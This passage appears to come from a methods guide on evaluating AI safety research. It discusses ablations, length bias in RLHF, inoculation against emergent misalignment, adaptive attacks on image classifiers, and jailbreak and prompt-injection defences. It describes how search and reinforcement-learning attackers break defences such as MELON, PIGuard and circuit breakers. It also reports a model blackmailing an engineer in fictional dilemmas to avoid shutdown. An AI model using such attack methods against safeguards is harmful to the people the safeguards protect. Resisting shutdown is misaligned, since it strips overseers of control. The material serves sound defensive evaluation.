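Short runs reduce the compute needed for the search. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model. Trying nine settings for 30% of a run each takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best two adds 1.4, for a total of 4.1, which is less than half the compute of nine full runs. It's worth finishing at least two because the correlation was weakest for the largest model.

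Tuning on a much smaller model saves compute, but it is less reliable than a short search on the model that the paper is about. Mahadik and colleagues found that the rankings of settings on their two smallest models were negatively correlated with the rankings on their three larger ones. If the best value is at the edge of the range searched, the researchers should widen the range before drawing conclusions. They should also choose settings on different data from the final test.

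Using the same modest-sized model for every method also reduces the compute needed. Amatya and colleagues trained all five factuality methods for the common comparison in about 140 GPU-hours, while reproducing FLAME at 70B took 547. A group that can't run even a short search can still publish its result if it states how many settings it tried for each method and claims only to have beaten the baseline at those settings.

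## Finding which part of a method does the work

A fair comparison can show that a method outperforms other methods, but papers usually also include a claim about which part of the method is responsible. Ablations test this second claim, which can be wrong even when the first is right. FactAlign's gain, for instance, depended on the general-purpose preference data that its developers mixed in.

### Removing, adding and replacing parts

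Most ablations remove one part from the finished method, which shows whether the method needs that part when all the others are present. Removal doesn't show what the part would achieve alone. It also misses redundancy, because if two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little. Removing a part may also change more than intended. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) describes a safety method that trains image-reading models on reasoning divided into perception, reasoning and decision steps. For the ablation, the developers deleted one kind of step from the training examples and had another model write a new answer from what remained, so the variants differ in their answers as well as their steps.

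Authors can also start from the untouched model and add parts one at a time. *R1-ACT* (2025) did this for a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Training on refusals made the model safer but damaged its reasoning. Adding a fixed structure for the safety reasoning preserved its reasoning ability, but the model refused too many harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless examples fixed most of that. The order matters because each part is tested on top of the earlier ones, so this design doesn't show what the 100 examples would do without the structure.

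Removing a part of a method often also removes training data, computing time or prompt text, any of which might matter by itself. Replacing the part with a random or empty version keeps these in place. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) involved in deceptive statements. It then tries to suppress deception by overwriting the selected heads' activity with activity from honest statements. One control overwrites an equal number of random heads, and another overwrites random heads from the same layers, in case some layers are more fragile. A third overwrites the selected heads with activity from other deceptive statements, which shouldn't suppress deception if the effect depends on using honest statements.

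A replacement has to match the original in everything except the part being tested, which is hard to arrange. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes training a model to look up safety policies as it reasons. To check that the data didn't explain the gain, the researchers built a substitute dataset with similar content but no lookups, and training on it gave a worse balance of safety and reasoning. But they also drew new prompts for the substitute and dropped two penalties from the reward, so the lookups weren't the only difference.

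### Testing two parts in all four combinations

None of these designs fully shows how two parts interact. To measure the interaction, researchers have to test the model with neither part, with each part alone, and with both. In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed 40% of the time with neither part, 30% with only part A, and 28% with only part B. A alone removes 10 percentage points and B alone removes 12, so if the effects add up, attacks on the model with both parts should succeed 18% of the time.

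If A and B together lower the rate to 12%, the drop is 28 points. That is 6 more than the expected 22, so the parts reinforce each other. If they lower it to 27%, the drop is 13 points, only one more than B achieves alone, so A is hardly worth including.

| Change in attack success (points) | If both give 12% | If both give 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Add A to the untouched model | −10 | −10 |
| Add B to the untouched model | −12 | −12 |
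| Remove A from the full method | +16 | +1 |
| Remove B from the full method | +18 | +3 |

In the right-hand column, an author who only removed parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they prevent about a third of the successful attacks. An author who added parts one at a time would credit A with 10 of the 13 points if A was added first, but with only one point if B was added first.

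The answer can also depend on the scale used to combine the effects. One can multiply the shares of attacks that get through instead of adding percentage points. A lets through 30/40 = 75% of the attacks that used to succeed and B lets through 70%, so together they should let through 52.5%, for a success rate of 21%. This suits two filters that work independently, because an attack has to pass both. A logistic regression multiplies odds. The odds of success are 0.67 with neither part, 0.43 with A and 0.39 with B, so the predicted odds with both are 0.43 × 0.39 / 0.67 = 0.25, or a success rate of 20%.

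A result of 12% is better than all three predictions, and 27% is worse than all three. But if both parts together give 20%, they interfere slightly on the first scale, reinforce each other slightly on the second and act independently on the third. Authors should use the threat model to choose the scale before they see the result.

### Retuning and repeated runs

*SaFeR-ToolKit* trains every variant with identical settings "to ensure fair comparison". If those settings were chosen for the full method, however, the other variants are at a disadvantage, and the removed part looks more important than it is. An ablated version is a baseline, so it needs as much tuning as the full method.

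Each variant also needs several training runs, because results depend on the random seed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that the strength of one unwanted effect varied widely from seed to seed. Interactions are especially hard to measure because they combine four uncertain numbers. If repeated runs of each variant have a standard deviation of 3 points, an interaction calculated from single runs has a standard deviation of √(4 × 3²) = 6 points, as large as the interaction in the example. Averaging four runs of each variant would halve that standard deviation.

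The test prompts also add noise. With a separate set of 100 prompts for each variant, the standard error of that interaction would be 8.7 points even if training were perfectly repeatable. Distinguishing 6 points from zero would take about 800 prompts per variant.

### Rewarding longer answers

Early RLHF researchers noted that the method made answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF depended on length. They trained 7B models with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic dialogue (RLCD).

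"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens. The table shows how often language models, used in place of human judges, preferred each version's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

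| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no further training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula ignores the content of an answer, yet it did about as well as the reward model. The last two rows make it harder to conclude that the judges simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone won 56% with an average of only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model lengthens its answers by adding description. Their results are strong evidence that these reward models added little, but weaker evidence that length itself won the comparisons.

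At least on Stack, a model could improve without writing longer answers. When the researchers balanced that dataset to remove the advantage of longer answers, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and beat standard RLHF in 57% of comparisons. With the same change on RLCD, the model won only 44%.

### What length-controlled evaluations found

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. Before this correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The correction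 narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models.

Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. Before the correction, a Mistral model trained with DPO led an older version of GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8%, and its answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the two were nearly level, at 30.0% and 30.2%. Chatbot Arena had a similar problem, and LMSYS (2024) introduced a ranking that controls for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists.

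Length still explains some reported gains but not others. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods whose answers grew to between 2,400 and 3,300 tokens while their length-controlled win rates stalled. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a new method for limiting length still outperformed two competing methods after the researchers controlled for length.

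The length correction needs both long and short answers from every model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for them, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. Extra length can also be useful, in which case controlling for it hides a real improvement. Neither length nor preference is a good measure of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety.

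### A case where the advertised part mattered

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

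The researchers then generated new examples with an extra instruction that led the model to discuss its ethics and values, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but in the new set it more often explained its choice. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

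Another dataset, in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma, lowered the rate to about 1%. Producing the dataset without revising the users' questions gave a rate of 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Producing it without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, gave 19%.

These ablations rule out the explanation that examples of good actions are enough. They don't quite isolate the effect of ethical reasoning, because a rewritten answer may also be clearer or more careful. A useful control would be a rewrite of equal length and quality that leaves out the reasons.

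### A case where the data and format explained the gain

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models become safer by thinking at length about whether a request is harmful. They fine-tuned four models on safe responses to harmful requests, varying the kind of reasoning that came before the answer. The table shows their results averaged over the four models and three kinds of attack.

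| Reasoning in the training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% |
| Long, copied from DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% |
| Long, from DeepSeek-R1 with better instructions | 5.7% |
| Short | 6.8% |
| Template listing eight categories of harm | 4.2% |
| None, only a fixed refusal | 31.5% |

Short and template reasoning did about as well as the best long reasoning, and long reasoning with the wrong content did badly. Much of the poor performance came from training examples in which DeepSeek-R1 rejected the harmful request but went back and forth over harmless details, such as a persona the attacker had asked for. On one model, removing examples with other risky patterns didn't help, but removing the back-and-forth examples as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21% with the same number of training examples.

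The average for the fixed refusal combines very different results. It did not help on the smallest model, while on Qwen3-14B it cut attack success to 1.3% but also lowered the score on a programming test from 63.9% to 25.9%. *Safety Tax* (2025) similarly found that training on direct refusals made a model safer than training on reasoning data did, but reduced its reasoning ability more. Some reasoning in the examples therefore seems useful, but it needn't be elaborate.

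Each attack used only 50 questions, so small differences in the table mean little. The short and template examples came from GPT-4o and the long ones from DeepSeek-R1, so the examples differed in source as well as length.

Better data doesn't explain every gain. In the sycophancy runs by Chen and colleagues, agents restricted to ordinary fine-tuning stayed far behind unrestricted agents, even when free to construct any training data.

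### Whether a method works for the stated reason

A comparison with a good baseline can support the claim that a method works. To test whether it works for the stated reason, researchers need an experiment that would come out differently if that reason were wrong.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined defences meant to make reasoning models deliberate before they answer or refuse. They could predict a model's eventual decision with up to 88% balanced accuracy from its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, since many requests are easy to classify. But switching reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and it never made models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The defences that changed behaviour did so mostly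 by making models refuse more requests of all kinds, without meaningfully increasing deliberation.

Inoculation prompting is a harder case because the evidence supports more than one explanation. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out after training. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. A placebo instruction that mentioned code but no errors didn't work, which supports the view that the instruction's meaning matters.

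Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested another explanation, that a model may learn to show a trait only when a particular instruction is present, whatever the instruction says. In five of their seven set-ups, irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed some traits. They used one training run per data point and couldn't determine how much of the effect this explanation accounts for, but they still think the method works mainly by genuine inoculation.

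*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports a mixed account. Inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less on three base models, and instructions that elicited the bad trait worked better than placebos. Two of the models had pretraining data chosen to encourage good behaviour, so the experiment resembles the two-by-two design above. The researchers found no interference between the two methods, but all three models had nearly the same rate of misalignment before inoculation, so the special pretraining had little effect that inoculation could have interfered with.

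The explanation matters because it predicts where a method will fail. If training has tied a model's bad behaviour to an instruction, similar instructions should bring that behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this in inoculated models, which could look safe under ordinary prompts but still misbehave broadly when a prompt resembled their training context. A reviewer could therefore accept that inoculation reduces misbehaviour under ordinary prompts but reject a claim that the model never learned to misbehave.

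## Testing a defence against attackers who know it

An attacker who knows why a defence works also knows what to attack, so testing it only against existing attacks is not enough. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates this with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which an attacker decodes by moving the letters back by 13. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails every time, but the cipher is no more secure, because the attacker can change the number too. Carlini adds that the defences in well over half of the 200 or so papers then available already stopped attacks that nobody had adapted to them, so another defence that did the same was not an improvement.

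Much of what researchers know about adaptive attacks comes from studying image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A common limit on the alteration is 8/255, which means no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure.

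Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image slightly in that direction, brings any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount back within the limit, and repeats.

### The procedure

Anyone proposing a defence should first specify the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Attackers must also stay within the threat model. Someone who fools a classifier by changing pixels more than the paper allowed has learned something useful about the defence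 but hasn't broken it.

The next step is to find what the defence relies on. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues read each defence's paper and code and wrote down reasons it might fail. They often found that a complicated defence depended on one or two components, so an attacker could concentrate on those. MELON, for example, depends on the attacker not planning for its second run.

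The attack should target that weak point and be as simple as possible, because a simple attack is easier to debug when it fails. Tramèr and colleagues added complexity only when they had to. They also checked that the loss an attack optimised corresponded to success. In some published evaluations, even optimising the loss perfectly might not have fooled the defence. Another common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adapted to an earlier defence.

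Researchers testing a defence should raise the attack's budget, meaning its steps, restarts or queries, until its success rate levels off. If doubling the number of steps still produces more successes, the reported robustness is partly a result of stopping the attack too early. They should also count an image as broken if any of their attacks broke it. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to zero.

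Attacks can have bugs, so they need testing too. An attack should succeed when the defence is switched off. It should also succeed every time if there is no limit on how much it can change an image, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else.

Finally, outsiders should try to break the defence. This is much easier if its developers release their code and the exact model they tested. In one study of nine defences, the attackers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

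Following these steps doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on the paper's checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push the pixel to the next level and fool the classifier.

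Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a simple way around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They run the image through the rounding as usual but calculate the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide an attack. For defences that mask gradients with randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A third kind of masking occurs in very long computations, where the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. They avoid it by rewriting the problem in different variables.

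They also list signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- attacks that don't use the gradient work better than attacks that do;
- random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate;
- the attack falls short of 100% even with no limit on the changes.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, showed the second sign. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under an attack with full access to the model. Images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, even though an attack with full access should be at least as effective. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's abrupt steps with a smooth slope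 when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

### What later tests found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access to the model, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye's team broke six of these completely and one partially.

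By 2020 nearly every defence paper included an adaptive attack, but these attacks could still miss serious weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent different strategies, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the claimed figures. Most were no more robust than an ordinary baseline model. The researchers needed no new attack techniques, which suggests that the defences' designers could have found the same weaknesses.

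When an attack fails, a reader can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test for this. They keep the defended network but replace its final layer. For each image, they train the new layer to distinguish copies with small changes from copies with the largest permitted changes. The modified classifier therefore has at least one known adversarial example, and an adequate attack should find one. They also try random search to check that the test isn't too easy.

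The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An attack's failure on this test means that the reported robustness is poor evidence for the defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

### Why adversarial training survived

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break were adversarial training and a close variant. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the objective as

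min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *θ* stands for the classifier's weights, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the loss. *S* is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within 8/255. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change *δ* that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, training alternates between the two. Each round uses PGD to attack the current classifier, then trains the classifier to label the attacked images correctly.

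This method doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. It adds no rounding or randomness that could disrupt the gradient, and the attack adapts to the defence throughout training. The protection depends on how well the search finds the inner maximum, so Mądry and colleagues tested the search. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at similar loss values, with no outliers. This suggests that attackers who use gradients would struggle to find a much worse change to an image, though one may still exist. They also published their code and invited others to attack their models.

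They also claimed only 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% a year later. The thermometer-encoded model, by contrast, had been trained against a weak attack and could not withstand a stronger one.

Adversarial training has stayed robust since then, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against changes outside the threat model used in training.

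### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that appeared to match adversarial training without its drawbacks. The defence has three parts. First, the classifier receives several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Second, it makes a separate prediction from each of many layers inside the network, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected. Third, a method called CrossMax combines these predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or category dominates, then takes roughly the third-highest score for each category instead of the average, which an attacker could distort by strongly fooling a single layer.

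They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. They also gave an unusual argument that the gradients were informative. When they let an attack freely change an image to resemble some category, people could recognise that category in the result, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers produce what looks like noise.

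In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier defences had tried the same ideas without success, including random transformations, several views of an image and predictions from internal layers. ME-Net had also produced interpretable changes, and it was one of the thirteen defences broken in 2020. Zhang and colleagues think this history was a reason to demand stronger evidence but not to dismiss the defence, since adversarial training also revived an idea that others had wrongly abandoned.

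The researchers first checked the original attack with the test that Zimmermann and colleagues had designed. The attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of cases, although every case contained one. An attack that misses 40% of known weaknesses can't show that a classifier is robust. A plot of the loss around an image was also full of sharp spikes, which largely disappeared when the researchers switched off the randomness.

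They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs on 100 images. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their largest models, so Zhang and colleagues trained smaller ones with the published code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
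| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly averaged out the randomness.

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came next, when the researchers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial images for that easier model, and tested the same images on the full defence. If CrossMax had provided real protection, these images should mostly have failed. Many of them fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had mainly been making adversarial examples harder to find.

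For the third step, they averaged the gradient over several random draws. Finally, they ran the attack for more iterations, averaged each gradient over up to 100 random draws, and switched to a loss that had worked in earlier attacks. Using more than 100 draws did not consistently improve the attack, so it had levelled off as the procedure requires. A separately developed attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, and accuracy fell to 10.9% when an image counted as broken if either attack fooled the classifier.

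The 11.3% comes from only 100 images, so it is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction. It is still far below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported seven years earlier under the same limit. It is above zero, though, so the defence may provide a little robustness.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of this critique reported even lower accuracy, near zero, but its attack had broken the 8/255 limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found the error when his own version of the attack gave different results. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change was therefore 8/255 after one round, about 16/255 after two and 24/255 after three. Fort writes that the change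 could reach twenty times the limit over twenty rounds, while the corrected critique gives a figure of ten times.

The attackers acknowledged the mistake, replaced the results and joined with a second group that had been testing the defence independently. Their new attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks those images against the original defence. The correction changed the size of the effect, but the original claim for the defence still did not hold. A reviewer should therefore ask for the same evidence from a paper that breaks a defence as from one that proposes a defence.

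Fort still disputes part of the conclusion. In a preliminary test of a larger model, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the limit correctly enforced. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house and a short list of categories, most chose "road", as the classifier had. This is a fair reason not to count every changed label as a failure, but he describes only two such images. Zhang and colleagues found that many of their attacked images did not look like the wrong category at all.

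### Twelve defences for language models

Testing became less rigorous when researchers moved from images to language models. Nasr and colleagues observe that most papers on jailbreaks and prompt injections used a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence. They re-tested twelve defences, using the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each one.

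All of their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing some text, scoring the system's response, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. The four families of attack differ in how they generate new text. Gradient attacks calculate which words to change, but this is unreliable because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and the researchers used it on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model revises its text over five rounds and then learns from whatever scored best. Search attacks keep a collection of past attempts and have a language model rewrite the better ones, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth family, people write the attacks. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the AI agent respond to each attempt.

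Three of the defences trained a model on existing attacks and did not generate new ones against it as it improved. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two of these, StruQ and circuit breakers. The third, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which search raised to 96%. RPO, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks. Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret key, failed every time.

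The researchers tested seven other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads untrusted text. The table shows attack success rates on 80 scenarios for two underlying models, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
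| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Attacks on MELON, another defence, worked more often when the attacker knew how it worked. On Llama 3.3, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with the details.

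GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. Much of this resistance came from the model itself, since the static attack never succeeded against it even without a defence. But Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. That difference is too large to be explained by the number of scenarios alone, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

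In 29 scenarios where people and the search attack faced the same systems, people succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, and several hundred might have tried. The best individual who attempted every scenario succeeded in 75%. An automated search, such as the one in *Claudini*, is therefore a sensible minimum test, but withstanding one is weak evidence that a defence will withstand human attackers.

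### Defences that the study left out

The twelve defences mostly relied on a model to recognise or ignore an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so this design would have made the attacks fail in most of the scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next action depends on what it reads.

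*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such defences against an attacker who knows the security policy, tries to forge the labels that mark where text came from, and tries to talk the user into approving a harmful action.

There is some evidence that ordinary software can stop attacks that models cannot. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a filter in the application's code checked each response before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Leaked secrets are probably an easy case, though, because a program can look for known strings far more reliably than it can recognise dangerous advice.

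### Whether unlimited attackers are realistic

A common reply to these studies is that real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) takes this view and measures risk as a function of the computation an attacker uses. Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether the defences work, and that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware isn't secure in the way good cryptography is. Athalye and colleagues similarly deny that a defence becomes more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

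The reply is weaker than it might seem against the study of twelve defences, because most of the attacks in that study needed few queries. In the AgentDojo tests, the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. With Gemini, the median was 13 queries without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting.

Still, some defences do raise costs. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost of a successful attack as

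average budget spent per attempted target / success rate,

and divides this by the same figure for the undefended model. With PIGuard on Gemini, the search failed in about 23 of 80 scenarios after using all 800 queries. Those failures alone used about 18,400 queries, or more than 300 for each of the 57 successes. But the median success took only 46 queries, so an attacker who could abandon difficult targets early would pay much less.

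The cost of finding an attack also matters less when the attack can be reused. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. A universal jailbreak is one that works on a large share of the requests in some area. Only the first attacker has to pay this amount, because anyone who obtains a copy of the jailbreak can use it almost for free until the developer blocks it.

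Authors can legitimately claim that a defence raises an attacker's costs, but they have to measure the increase and assume that the attacker knows the design, since an attacker with little money can still read a published paper. The most useful result is a curve of attack success against budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can block an attacker who keeps trying.

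The curve also has to be measured on the finished defence. Attackers can adapt to any change made after testing, so the last round of attacks should come after the last revision. *CoER* (2026), for example, develops a defence by training an attacker and a defender against each other. Its evaluation varies the attack budget and includes an attacker that keeps optimising after the defender has stopped changing.

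## Unlearning and circuit breakers, from publication to later tests

Two techniques from 2024 show how the evidence about a defence can change after publication. Researchers designed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and circuit breakers to interrupt a model once it begins a harmful answer. Both scramble the model's internal activity, and circuit breakers are partly based on RMU. Other researchers had published critical tests of both by the end of the year.

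### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method along with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions meant to measure dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts instead wrote questions about neighbouring or preparatory knowledge. They also held back 122 biology questions that seemed too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the proxy is reasonable.

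RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous topic, and the retain set covers things the model should still know. Training adjusts a few of the model's lower layers to minimise

average over the forget set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

Here *h*(*t*) is the model's internal activity at token *t*, written as a list of numbers, and *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's activity at the same token. The double bars measure distance. The vector **u** is random but fixed during training, *c* sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activity for all dangerous text towards one meaningless point, while the second keeps the activity for other text where it was. After training, the later layers receive noise whenever a dangerous topic comes up, and the model writes gibberish.

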